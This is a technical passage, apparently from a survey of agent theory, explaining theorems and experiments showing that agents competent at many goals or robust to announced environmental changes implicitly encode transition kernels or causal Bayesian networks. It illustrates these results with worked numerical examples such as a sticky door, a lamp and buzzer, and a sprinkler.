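The first action commits the robot to one of the options. After each try it has to get back to the door, but it can always do so eventually, so the rest of the environment doesn't affect its best chance of success. That chance depends only on X, the number of times the door opens in N independent tries. It is P(X ≤ k) for the first option and P(X > k) for the second. With N = 10 and P = 0.3, the chances are:

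| k | At most k openings | More than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 |

A perfect agent turns right for k = 0, 1 and 2, and left from k = 3 onwards. Dividing the switching point by the number of tries gives an estimate of 3/10 = 0.3. This happens to be exact, but any P between about 0.26 and 0.36 would lead to the same switch. In general, a perfect agent switches at the median of X, which is never more than 1 away from the average NP, so the estimate is off by at most 1/N.

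The observer needs to see only the robot's first action for each k, not any of the pushing. Asking the same questions about every other combination of state, action and next state gives the observer the whole kernel. Varying k serves the same purpose as varying the penalty did for the agent that could set X to 1.

An imperfect agent can switch at the wrong k only where the two options are about equally good. It can pick "at most k" only if P(X ≤ k) is at least (1 − δ) times P(X > k), and "more than k" only if P(X > k) is at least (1 − δ) times P(X ≤ k). With δ = 0.4, the robot could pick "at most 2", because 0.383 is more than 60% of 0.617. It couldn't pick "at most 1" or "more than 3", so it switches at 2 or 3, and the estimate is 0.2 or 0.3.

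### The error bound

Let k\* be the switching point. The limits on the agent's choices imply that P(X ≤ k\*) and P(X ≥ k\*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability can lie far from the average, so k\* can't be far from NP:

|k\*/N − P| ≤ √(P(1−P) / (N(1−δ)))

Each try takes two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the opening turn is another. The goal depth is therefore n = 2N + 1, and in terms of depth the bound is

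|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

where P̂ is the estimate. For P = 0.3, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, this is √(0.42/47.04), or about 0.094.

The bound is pessimistic for these numbers. A depth of 50 allows 24 tries. The door opens at most 6 times with probability 0.39 and at most 7 times with probability 0.56, so every agent with δ = 0.04 must switch at exactly 7. This gives an estimate of 7/24, or 0.292. Richens and colleagues also show that for small δ and large n, the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√n plus 1/n, which is faster than in the general formula.

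Even a poor agent's behavior is enough to estimate the kernel if the agent can handle deep enough goals. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the attainable success has the same error bound of 0.094 at a goal depth of about 471. The estimate is exact for transitions that are certain or impossible, because no agent with δ below 1 picks an option that can't succeed. But it can miss rare transitions. If the door opens once in a thousand tries, an agent with δ = 0.04 and n = 50 can act as if it never opens.

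Richens and colleagues conclude that learning such a policy is informationally equivalent to learning the kernel. For an imperfect agent, the equivalence is only approximate. If the kernel recovered from the agent were off by 0.09, someone who planned with it might do much worse at deep goals than the agent itself.

The result also depends on which goals the agent must be able to achieve. If a robot only has to reach certain rooms and has a better route than the sticky door, it never needs to know how often the door opens. The goals in the proof require it to use the door and count the openings, which few people would ask a robot to do. But the proof needs only about N of these goals for each transition, and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also work. They suggest that this could explain how training on a limited range of tasks produces abilities that nobody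 trained for, because the information needed for the training tasks is also enough to plan for any other goal.

### An experiment with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour.

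The test used a simpler procedure than the proof, with runs of successes or failures instead of counts. For example, the agent might have to choose between ten failures in a row and k successes in a row. If P = 0.3, ten failures have a probability of 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. A perfect agent prefers the successes for k = 2, which have a probability of 0.3² = 0.09, but prefers the failures for k = 3, because 0.3³ = 0.027. The estimate of P is the value that would make the two options equally likely at the midpoint, k = 2.5, which is 0.276.

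The average error in the recovered probabilities depended on the amount of training data and the depth of the goals in the test:

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Richens and colleagues measured each agent's competence by the greatest goal depth, n, at which its average failure rate was at most 0.04. The error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), so agents that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error. The theorem gave no guarantee for these agents, because each failed some goals completely.

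A small mistake about a probability can cause such a failure. Suppose P is 0.3 but the agent takes it to be 0.35, and it has to choose between 35 successes in a row and 100 failures in a row. It picks the successes, which are only about 0.15% as likely as the failures. But the run of failures itself has a chance of only about 3 in 10¹⁶, so the mistake hardly matters in practice. The goals in the proof don't have this problem, because the better option always succeeds at least half the time.

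Beyond a depth of about 50, asking about deeper goals barely reduced the error. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own limited knowledge, since 500 random steps include only about five tries of each of the 100 combinations of state and action. Twenty times as much data cut the error by a factor of five, about what one would expect from the larger sample alone.

All the agents were model-based, and each estimated a kernel from its data and planned with it. The recovery procedure had access only to their policies, so it did extract the information from behaviour. But the experiment does not show whether the procedure could also recover a model from a model-free agent with equally uneven competence.

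### Competence at some goals only

No real agent is good at every goal up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when depth is unlimited, uniform competence is impossible for a non-optimal memoryless policy, meaning one that chooses its action from the goal and the current state alone. For any δ below 1, such a non-optimal policy does worse on some goal than δ allows.

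The proof takes a goal at which the agent falls short of the best attainable chance of success and requires the agent to achieve it many times in a row. If the agent's chance of succeeding once is 99% of the best attainable, its chance of succeeding 69 times in a row is 0.99⁶⁹ of the best attainable, or just under half.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which sets a maximum depth. The proof also assumes that the agent treats each repetition as it treats the goal on its own, but an agent that receives the whole goal in advance could act differently. If it fell 1% short on a single goal and was perfect at all the others, its failure rate would be 1% at any depth. Unlike the agents in the original theorem, which can remember what they have done, memoryless policies also can't push a door and later knock on it from the same spot. Still, small shortfalls tend to add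 up over long tasks, so a guarantee that covers only some of the environment is more realistic.

Lu and colleagues give such a guarantee for one transition at a time. It requires competence only at a small set of goals about that transition. In these goals, the agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in N tries. With ten tries and P = 0.3, the chances of 2, 3 and 4 successes are 0.233, 0.267 and 0.200. A perfect agent therefore prefers 3 to 2, and also 3 to 4. This places P between 3/11 and 4/11, and the estimate is the midpoint, 0.318. For agents with δ below 0.5, the error is at most

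1/(2(N+1)(1−2δ)) + δP(1−P)/(1−2δ)

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.04 and N = 50, this comes to about 0.020. The N in this formula is the number of tries, while the n in the earlier bound is the goal depth, so 0.020 isn't directly comparable with 0.094. The bounds for equal goals are:

| | Depth 50 (about 24 tries) | Depth 101 (50 tries) |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, all goals | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| Lu and colleagues, one transition | 0.030 | 0.020 |

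Lu and colleagues compare 0.67% with 5.31% at "n = 100", but this exaggerates the improvement because they put the number of tries into one formula and the depth into the other.

Their bound isn't better at every depth either. As N grows, its first term goes to zero but its second stays at 0.009 for these numbers. The older bound keeps falling and becomes smaller than theirs after about 2,500 tries. With that many tries, r and r + 1 successes are almost equally likely over a wide range of r, so an agent with a small failure rate can choose either.

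Lu and colleagues determine which transitions the guarantee covers by testing whether the agent's choices fit each transition's true probability. The tester must already know that probability, from a simulator or separate data, so the method is useful for auditing an agent but not for learning about an unknown environment. Without this check, an observer who assumes the agent is competent can go wrong. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, any model in which it would do well at them must differ from the true transition kernel.

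They tried the method in a maze with 625 cells, using agents that planned with a model estimated from limited experience. An agent fetched a key and reached a door by a nearly optimal route when both were at transitions that had passed the test. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed the test, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops.

### Low regret on average

*What Capable Agents Must Know* relaxes the assumptions in another way. The agent has to do well only on average over the either-or goals about counts, and it can choose its actions at random. (The paper also treats agents that can't see the whole state.)

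The proof relates regret to the probability of choosing the worse option. If the better option succeeds with probability ½ + m, choosing the worse one with probability w causes a relative regret of

w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

For example, if the better option succeeds 70% of the time, then m = 0.2, and an agent with a regret of 0.04 can choose the worse option at most 7% of the time. If the options are almost equally likely to succeed, the agent can have low regret whichever it chooses. But this happens only when k is close to the average number of successes, so it affects few questions.

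A random policy has no sharp switching point, so the observer adds up the probability that the agent picks "more than k" over all values of k. This sum equals the switching point for a perfect agent and is close to it for a good one. The observer then subtracts ½ and divides by N to get the estimate.

These weaker assumptions make the bound much looser. If every transition had P = 0.3, an average regret of 0.04 over goals with 50 tries would guarantee only that the average error is at most about 0.26 plus a term that shrinks as 1/N. As the goals get deeper, the bound approaches the average regret, 0.04.

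An average can also hide serious mistakes. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An average error of 0.01 could mean that 20 of them are completely wrong, and an important plan might depend on one of those.

### What a single reward reveals

Many agents pursue just one objective. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much such an agent's policy reveals. Their agent collects rewards that depend on the state, and it has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal for their total or average over time. An observer who initially considers all kernels equally likely learns exactly

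(number of states) × log₂(number of actions) bits

from the policy, as long as the reward isn't the same in every state. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits.

The proof works by counting policies, of which there are 5²⁰ with 20 states and 5 actions. Relabelling the actions in some states turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Because ties have probability zero, learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to 1 in 5²⁰, whatever the reward is.

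The kernel of such an environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities, and 46 bits can't determine them with any precision. The policy gives the best action in each state, but not the action's effects or how much better it is than the alternatives. In the two-armed bandit, the policy contains only one bit, which identifies the lever that pays more often.

The figure also depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who knew that the action "left" usually moves the agent left would learn less from seeing the agent use it. Harwood and colleagues find the goals in the multi-step theorem unnatural and consider maximising one reward the more standard case. Their result doesn't cover policies that are good but not optimal, and it doesn't bound the error for any particular transition. Together, the two theorems suggest that the knowledge an agent needs depends heavily on how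 many goals it has to reach, even if its environment stays the same.

### What is causal in a transition kernel

The kernel gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities are level 2 knowledge about the agent's own actions if choosing an action counts as an intervention, so that P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, do(a)). *What Capable Agents Must Know* makes this assumption explicit. If the two probabilities differ by up to ε, the bound on the error in the level 2 answers grows by ε.

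The assumption fails if there is a confounder. For instance, a low battery might lead a robot to try the nearest door and also make it push more weakly. The problem disappears if the battery level is part of the state and the robot can observe it. In the setting of Richens and colleagues, the agent's choice depends only on its goal and what it has observed, so no hidden cause can influence both the choice and its outcome.

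The kernel treats states differently from actions, because the agent sets the action but only observes the state. In the kernel, a low barometer reading today can raise the probability of a storm tomorrow, although barometers don't cause storms. An agent that can't tamper with the barometer can still plan correctly with this probability. Its knowledge is at level 2 for its actions but may be only at level 1 for the barometer.

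The kernel also does not determine how variables that change together affect each other. Suppose that pressing a button makes a lamp and a buzzer each come on half the time, and that they are both on or both off 80% of the time, like X and Y in the earlier example. The kernel is the same whether the lamp triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the lamp, so an agent that can only press the button has the same best policy for every goal in both cases. Richens and colleagues point out that almost all kernels are compatible with either direction, and conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals.

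How much the kernel reveals about the lamp and the buzzer therefore depends on which actions the agent can take. Suppose it could also press the button with the lamp unplugged. The buzzer would then sound 20% of the time if the lamp triggers the buzzer, and 50% if the buzzer triggers the lamp. An agent competent at goals involving this action would need to know which triggers the other. Richens and colleagues leave it to future work to determine exactly how much causal knowledge their theorem implies.

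Even a perfectly accurate kernel isn't generally enough to answer level 3 questions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves this using two environments that work like the two coin models, with the agent's action in place of X and the next state in place of Y. The exception is again a deterministic environment, where the kernel determines what any other action would have led to.

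## Adapting to any announced change in the environment

An accurate transition kernel lets an agent plan for any goal, but only while the environment behaves the same way. After a change, the agent has to work out which of its probabilities still hold. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a medical assistant that has learned to diagnose a disease from records of people's symptoms and painkiller use. People in the records take painkillers when they feel ill, so painkiller use is evidence of the disease. When a patient says that a doctor has prescribed daily painkillers for recurring headaches, that patient's painkiller use is no longer evidence of the disease, and a lack of pain is poor evidence of health because the drug may be hiding the pain. An assistant can make both corrections if it knows that illness leads people to take painkillers and that painkillers reduce symptoms, but it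 can't make them from the correlations in the records alone.

Richens and Everitt proved that this need for causal knowledge is general. If an agent has low regret after every change in a broad class, an observer can use the agent's policy to compute a causal Bayesian network of the environment.

### An agent that hears what has changed

The proof models the agent's task as a causal influence diagram, which is a causal Bayesian network with two extra variables, a decision D and a utility U. The arrows into D come from the variables the agent observes, and the agent supplies D's probability table by choosing a policy. U is the payoff, a known function of its parents. The other variables make up the environment and must include every common cause, but the agent may observe only some of them, or none. In the medical case, the environment consists of the disease, painkiller use, symptoms and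 demographics. D is the diagnosis, and U depends on whether it is right.

The changes are local interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f is a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables. Setting a variable to a constant is one example, and so is swapping 0 and 1 or adding 3. The variable's new table is

P(v | pa; σ) = Σ P(v′ | pa), with the sum running over all v′ for which f(v′) = v

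where σ stands for the intervention. Richens and Everitt restrict themselves to such changes because they make sense whatever the causal graph is. By contrast, the announcement "from now on, Y will respond to X in the following way" would create a causal loop if Y is a cause of X. An observer who used it would be assuming part of the graph that the proof is supposed to recover.

Changes can also be mixtures, in which one local intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Adding random noise to a variable is a mixture of many small shifts. Hiding some of the agent's observations counts as a change too.

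Someone tells the agent which σ has occurred, and the agent responds with a policy, without retraining in the changed environment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and calls an agent "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal after every change.

Assuming that changes are announced strengthens a proof that causal knowledge is necessary, even though real agents often have to notice changes for themselves. An agent that can cope with unannounced changes can also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so coping with unannounced changes requires at least as much knowledge.

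### The three theorems

Richens and Everitt proved the following:

1. *Exact recovery.* If an agent's policy is optimal after every mixture of local interventions, the policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of the payoff.
2. *Approximate recovery.* If the agent's regret is at most δ after each of these changes, the policies determine an approximate network. For small δ, the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ.
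3. *Sufficiency.* This is the converse described earlier: a network with small errors is enough to compute a policy with small regret. It holds for any payoff that depends on the network's variables, after any change to their tables that the graph allows.

The third theorem was largely known before. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), a later example of the same approach, represents shifts as interventions on a causal model. This makes it possible to evaluate a policy under a specified shift even when the agent sees only part of the state.

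The first two theorems rest on three assumptions. One is that the agent's decision affects the payoff but nothing else in the environment. This is true of most prediction tasks, such as diagnosis, but not of a robot that moves things around. Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without this assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025) extends it to tasks in which actions do affect the environment.

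Another assumption, domain dependence, is that the best policy depends on the distribution of the environment's variables. This implies that no decision is best in every state. If one were, an agent could be robust by always making it, and its policy would reveal nothing about the environment's causal structure.

Finally, the theorems hold only for "almost all" environments and payoffs, in the same measure-zero sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. Suppose a forecaster earns a prize for a correct forecast, plus a bonus that depends on the firm's profits. Profits affect the payoff, but the bonus is the same whatever the forecast is, so even a perfectly robust forecaster doesn't need to know what drives profits. In Richens and Everitt's example, the payoff is D + Y, and a variable X affects only the spread of Y, so X never changes the best decision. These exceptions have measure zero because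 even a slight interaction between the decision and the other part of the payoff would remove them. But people often design payoffs as simple sums, so such cases may be more common in practice than "measure zero" suggests.

### How a switch reveals a probability

*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through the core of the proof with numbers. All variables are 0 or 1, and the agent earns 1 if its decision D matches Y. The paper calls this payoff "AND", but its figures are for matching. With a true AND, D = 1 would never be the worse choice, so domain dependence would fail. The observer knows the payoff and wants to find out how X affects Y, but can see only the agent's decisions.

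The observer first announces that X will be 0, and the agent chooses D = 0. From this, the observer learns only that Y is more likely to be 0 than 1. To find the exact probability, the observer needs to compare this case with one whose outcome is known. If Y itself is set to 1, D = 1 is certain to earn 1 and D = 0 is certain to earn nothing. So the observer announces a mixture in which X will be set to 0 with probability q and Y will be set to 1 with probability 1 − q.

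Write p for P(Y=0 | do(X=0)). In the mixture, D = 0 earns pq on average and D = 1 earns 1 − pq. In the example p is 0.7, although the observer doesn't know this yet:

| q | D = 0 earns | D = 1 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 5/7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A perfect agent chooses D = 1 when q is below 5/7 and D = 0 when it is above. At the switching point, pq = 1 − pq, so p = 1/(2q) = 7/10. The observer can find the switching point by trying many random values of q and recording the share of them for which the agent chooses D = 1.

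The mixture has the same purpose as the penalty for setting X to 1 and the either-or goals about a sticky door. For payoffs in general, let Δ₀ be the advantage of D = 1 over D = 0 under the intervention whose result the observer knows, and Δ its advantage under the other intervention. The two decisions are equally good when qΔ + (1 − q)Δ₀ = 0, so

Δ = Δ₀(1 − 1/q)

Here Δ₀ is 1 and q is 5/7, so Δ = −0.4, which is 0.3 − 0.7. Domain dependence ensures that a suitable comparison always exists, because whatever the agent decides after a change, another decision would be better in some state.

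The observer then repeats the procedure for do(X=1). The agent now chooses D = 1, so the observer must use setting Y to 0 as the comparison. The agent switches at q = 5/9, which gives P(Y=0 | do(X=1)) = 0.1. Since 0.7 and 0.1 differ, X is a cause of Y. In an environment with more variables, the observer fixes all the others while varying X, so that a difference reveals a direct arrow rather than only an influence through another variable.

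### Working upstream

The observer can now find out how often X is 0 when nobody sets it. Suppose the announcement mentions only Y: with probability 1 − q someone will set Y to 0, and otherwise nothing will change. If the agent switches at q = 5/6, then P(Y=0) without any intervention is 0.4. The observer already knows that Y is 0 with probability 0.7 when X is 0, and with probability 0.1 when X is 1. Writing r for P(X=0),

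0.7r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.4

so r = 0.5. If X has causes of its own, the observer can fix them at various values and repeat the calculation for each. The full proof starts with the variables that directly determine the payoff and moves upstream in this way, using the tables it has already recovered to find the next one.

The agent has to cope with such a varied set of changes for two reasons. First, a variable may have more than two values, which would leave several unknowns in one equation. The observer therefore announces a local intervention that leaves one value as it is and turns all the others into a single second value, leaving only one unknown. Second, a variable may matter to the agent only as evidence, such as a symptom that affects the payoff only because the agent sees it. The observer then hides everything else from the agent and examines how the decision depends on the symptom,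 which reveals how the symptom relates to its causes.

The recovered network includes only variables that affect the payoff or help to explain what the agent sees. It can include variables the agent has never observed.

### Agents that make mistakes

An agent with small regret can switch decisions only near the optimal switching point. In the mixture above, D = 0 earns 1.4q − 1 more than D = 1. If the agent's regret never exceeds 0.05, it can choose wrongly only when this difference is between −0.05 and 0.05, so only when q is between about 0.68 and 0.75. The observer's estimate of p is therefore between 0.67 and 0.74. The estimate stays within these limits even if the agent switches several times in that range of q, because the share of q values at which it chooses D = 1 is still between about 0.68 and 0.75.

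Such errors can hide weak arrows. If P(Y=0 | do(X=1)) were 0.68 instead of 0.1, the observer couldn't tell whether it differed from 0.7. Richens and Everitt's procedure adds an arrow only if the ranges of possible values don't overlap. The graph it produces therefore contains no false arrows, but may lack true ones whose effects are small compared with the regret.

An error proportional to δ can still be large for variables far upstream. To find r in the last example, the observer has to divide by 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which enlarges any error in the estimate of P(Y=0). If every link in a chain has an effect of 0.6, five links magnify an error about thirteen times. The observer may therefore learn very little about remote causes from an agent's policy, even if the agent has low regret. This is reasonable, since a remote cause with a weak effect on the payoff rarely changes the best decision.

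### A test on random environments

Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, X and Y. They chose the joint distribution, the payoffs and the direction of the arrow between X and Y at random.

They use the example of a doctor deciding whether to give patients pain relief. The benefit depends on which of two diseases a patient has. Nobody can observe either disease directly, but treatments can cure them. If the doctor adjusts pain relief well whenever a treatment has removed one disease, an observer can infer from these adjustments how common the diseases are and which one causes the other.

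The test used simulated agents that chose at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. Richens and Everitt expressed the bound as a share of the difference in expected payoff between the two decisions before any change. With a bound of 30%, the procedure still found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors appeared to grow less than proportionally with the regret.

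The procedure can tolerate considerable regret in small environments. But these agents made their mistakes at random, which is a favourable case. A trained system could make the same mistake every time, such as ignoring all announcements about one of the diseases, and then the observer's errors would not average out. The procedure was also given a lot of information in advance: the payoffs, which variables existed, and the fact that one of two arrows was present.

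### Why all shifts together determine level 2

A causal Bayesian network determines every answer at levels 1 and 2, so an agent's optimal policies for all local changes determine these answers for all variables upstream of the payoff. Richens and Everitt call such a set of policies "L2-complete". The policies are only a part of level 2, since each identifies a best decision after some intervention, but the theorem shows that the rest of level 2 almost always follows from them.

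They find this surprising because one might expect policies that concern a single payoff to contain only a few causal relations. In the diagnosis example, the policies even determine how demographics affect painkiller use. The result is less surprising given how many policies there are. The agent has to respond correctly to every value of q in every mixture, so each of its switching points is an exact number. An agent that had to respond only to "X is now 0" and "X is now 1" would reveal two comparisons and no probabilities.

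The mixtures also make the premise very demanding. Few people would ask a doctor how to treat patients who had been given a cure with probability 5/7 and a disease otherwise. The agent must also handle changes to every upstream variable, including those that nobody can manipulate. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that this is a large set of changes, and they expect agents robust to fewer changes to reveal a less complete model.

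The objection that the premise already contains the conclusion has some force, since an agent can arguably use an announcement about an intervention only if it understands interventions. The theorems show that robustness and the network are informationally equivalent, so assuming one amounts to assuming the other. Richens and colleagues later made the same point when they warned that some methods of searching for models inside networks risk circular reasoning. But robustness is defined only by payoffs, not by how the agent arrives at its decisions, and it was an open question whether good decisions about one payoff could come from something less than a causal model. The theorems show that they can't when the agent must adapt to the full set of changes.

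However, adapting to announced changes of this kind does not require level 3 (counterfactual) knowledge. By the sufficiency theorem, an agent needs only the network. Two environments with the same network but different counterfactuals, like the two coin models, have the same best policy after every such change.

The sufficiency theorem also implies that an agent that is robust at one task has the information it needs for any other task involving the same variables. Like the theorem about goals, this could explain how narrow training leads to general competence. But Richens and Everitt caution that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn one. If the training data fit several models that call for different decisions, no training method can reliably produce a robust agent.

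### The causal problem hidden in transfer learning

Supervised learning has the same difficulty when a system learns to predict a label Y from features X and people then use it where the data are different. Researchers call the change covariate shift if it is in the features and label shift if it is in the labels. Richens and Everitt model these as interventions on X and Y, respectively.

In the earlier example, where X and Y agree 80% of the time, the rule of guessing that Y equals X still works after X is inverted only if X causes Y, and after Y is inverted only if Y causes X. Whichever inversion is announced, a learner that knows only the joint distribution can't guarantee a lower regret than the 0.3 it would get by tossing a coin. To do better, it has to find out which variable causes the other.

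Richens and Everitt conclude that transfer learning involves an implicit causal discovery problem. If certain data can't determine the direction of causation, no algorithm can use those data to guarantee low regret after all such shifts. The converse also holds, so extra assumptions that identify the direction, such as linear equations with non-Gaussian noise, make the transfer possible.

Sometimes a learner also has unlabelled data from the changed environment. Suppose someone sets Y to 1 in every case, and the learner sees only the new values of X. The share of cases where X is 1 rises from 50% to 80% if Y causes X, but stays at 50% if X causes Y. A hundred unlabelled cases are therefore enough to establish the causal direction almost beyond doubt. Unlabelled data from a covariate shift don't help in this way. If someone inverts X, it is still 1 in 50% of cases whichever variable is the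 cause, and the learner doesn't see what happened to Y.

These conclusions concern guarantees over a whole range of shifts. A particular shift may leave the best rule unchanged. If someone replaces X with a coin toss in half of all cases, guessing that Y equals X is right 80% of the time if X causes Y and 65% of the time if Y causes X. This is the best rule either way, so the learner doesn't need to know which variable causes the other.

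### New goals and new environments compared

Richens and colleagues concluded from the 2024 theorem and their own that adapting to changes requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. The lamp (X) and the buzzer (Y) from the last section illustrate the argument. Each is on half the time, and they are in the same state 80% of the time. An agent that can only press the button can be perfect at all goals without knowing which one triggers the other.

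Now someone announces that a technician will switch the lamp on directly, whatever the buzzer does. The agent can take a sure payoff of 0.6, or bet on the buzzer and earn 1 if it sounds. If the lamp triggers the buzzer, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8 and the agent should bet. If the buzzer triggers the lamp, the probability is still 0.5 and the agent should take the 0.6.

An agent that doesn't know the direction loses 0.2 on average by declining the bet in the first world, or 0.1 by accepting it in the second. It can best limit its losses by betting with probability 2/3, which gives a regret of about 0.067 in both worlds. Greater skill at reaching goals with the button would not lower this regret. This establishes half of the claim, that adapting to some changes requires knowledge that pursuing new goals doesn't.

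Adapting to every change requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals only if the payoff depends, directly or indirectly, on all the variables that the goals concern. Suppose the buzzer triggers the lamp, and the agent's only task is to bet on the buzzer without seeing the lamp. The lamp doesn't affect the payoff, so the agent can be optimal after every change without knowing anything about the lamp. An agent that also has to reach goals involving the lamp needs to know how often it comes on.

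The two theorems also assume different settings. In the theorem about goals, the agent sees the whole state, its actions change the environment, and it pursues goals with many steps. In the 2024 theorem, part of the environment may be hidden, and the agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment. The lamp example uses the idea of a shift from one setting in the other.

We can make a cleaner comparison within the 2024 setting by letting the payoff vary instead of the environment. Since the decision doesn't affect the environment, the expected payoff of a decision d is

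Σ P(c | observations) U(d, c)

where c runs over the states of the environment. The conditional probabilities are at level 1, and they are enough for every payoff. They are also necessary. If the agent can choose between a bet on Y = 1 and a sure amount, the amount at which it switches equals the probability of Y = 1 given what it has observed. (The one-step goals that revealed no probabilities had no sure amount to compare with.) For a single decision of this kind, the requirements are:

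| The agent has to be optimal for | Its policy encodes |
|---|---|
| one payoff in one environment | the best decision for each observation |
| every payoff in one environment | the probabilities of the environment's states given each observation (level 1) |
| one payoff after every local change | for almost all environments, the causal network upstream of the payoff (level 2) |

### A hierarchy of abilities

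The table looks much like the "agential version" of Pearl's hierarchy that Richens and colleagues suggest. In 2024, Richens and Everitt had already listed mapping capabilities to the causal hierarchy as future work. But an ability doesn't have a fixed place in the hierarchy. Reaching new goals requires only level 1 knowledge when the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. When its actions do change the environment, the same ability requires the transition kernel, which is level 2 knowledge about those actions. If those actions include switching on just the lamp, the kernel already contains the answer to the technician's bet, which removes this part of the gap between reaching new goals and adapting to changes.

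The range of tasks matters as much as the kind. An agent that has to handle one announced inversion of X needs to know only the direction of one arrow. An agent that has to reach deep goals throughout a large environment needs thousands of accurate probabilities, even though reaching goals is supposedly the lesser ability. Pearl's levels avoid this problem because each level includes the ones below it. Abilities are ordered this way only if the tasks that define the higher one include the tasks that define the lower one, or at least determine the answers to them.

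The proposal is therefore best understood as a partial order, in which only some pairs of abilities are ranked. The lamp example establishes one such ranking, provided the payoff depends on everything the goals concern. A full comparison would need both kinds of task in one setting. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose goals and environment both vary, but the agent must also learn from experience which environment it is in, because nobody tells it.

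## Changes the agent causes, must infer or cannot fully observe

The main theorems so far each rely on at least one simplifying assumption: that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, that the agent is told about every change, or that it sees the whole state. None of these holds for a factory robot that moves things around, has to notice for itself that a conveyor belt has sped up, and can't see inside the boxes it carries. Researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time, and in each case a different part of the causal requirement still holds.

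### When actions affect the environment

In a mediated task, the agent's action affects its payoff through the environment. One example is an AI system that controls a lawn sprinkler. It sees the month, which influences whether it rains, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The system gets a reward for wet grass and a penalty for running the sprinkler. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem to such tasks.

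Their proof is an algorithm, LearnCID, with which an observer extracts the model from the agent's decisions. Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, list what the observer has to know beforehand:

- which variables exist, with no common cause missing
- exactly how the payoff depends on the decision and the other variables
- what the agent observes, which variables its decision directly affects, and what else directly affects those variables
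- the probability tables of the variables that the decision directly affects

The agent's policy must also be optimal after every mixture of local interventions. The observer then searches backwards from the payoff:

1. Start with the variables that directly determine the payoff, leaving out those that the decision affects.
2. To study one of them, X, announce fixed values for all the other variables except those between X and the payoff.
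3. Mix this announcement with one whose result is known, and find the probability q at which the agent switches decisions. As in the unmediated case, q gives the advantage Δ of one decision over another.
4. Use the tables already known to calculate what that advantage would be for each value of X. Comparing these figures with Δ gives the probability of each value.
5. Change one of the fixed variables, Y, and repeat. If the probabilities for X change, Y is a direct cause of X, so study Y later.
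6. When no variables with a path to the payoff remain, continue with those that the agent observes, and work upstream from there.

If β(x) is the advantage when X = x and β(x′) the advantage when X has its other value, then Δ is their average, weighted by probability. Step 4 therefore uses

P(x) = (Δ − β(x′)) / (β(x) − β(x′))

Suppose the grass is wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler runs. Wet grass adds 1 to the agent's reward, and running the sprinkler subtracts 0.2, so running it raises the reward by 0.8 on a dry day and lowers it by 0.2 on a rainy one. To find out how likely rain is in July, the observer tells the agent that the month is July and that someone will make it rain with probability 1 − q. The agent runs the sprinkler when q is above 1/3 and leaves it off when q is below that. By the formula from the last section, Δ = −0.2 × (1 − 3) = 0.4, so the probability of rain is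 (0.4 − 0.8)/(−0.2 − 0.8) = 0.4. If the same procedure gives a different probability for January, the month is a cause of rain.

The theorem also requires that no decision be best for every fixed state of the variables that directly determine the payoff. The sprinkler task seems to violate this condition. Once the wetness of the grass is fixed, running the sprinkler only costs money, so leaving it off is always best. The calculation still worked because its comparison was guaranteed rain, not a fixed state of the grass. Ceriscioli and Mohan note that in mediated tasks their condition is stronger than domain dependence. But payoffs of the form "result minus the cost of acting" are very common, and the theorem as they state it there doesn't cover them.

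### What stays unknown about the agent's own actions

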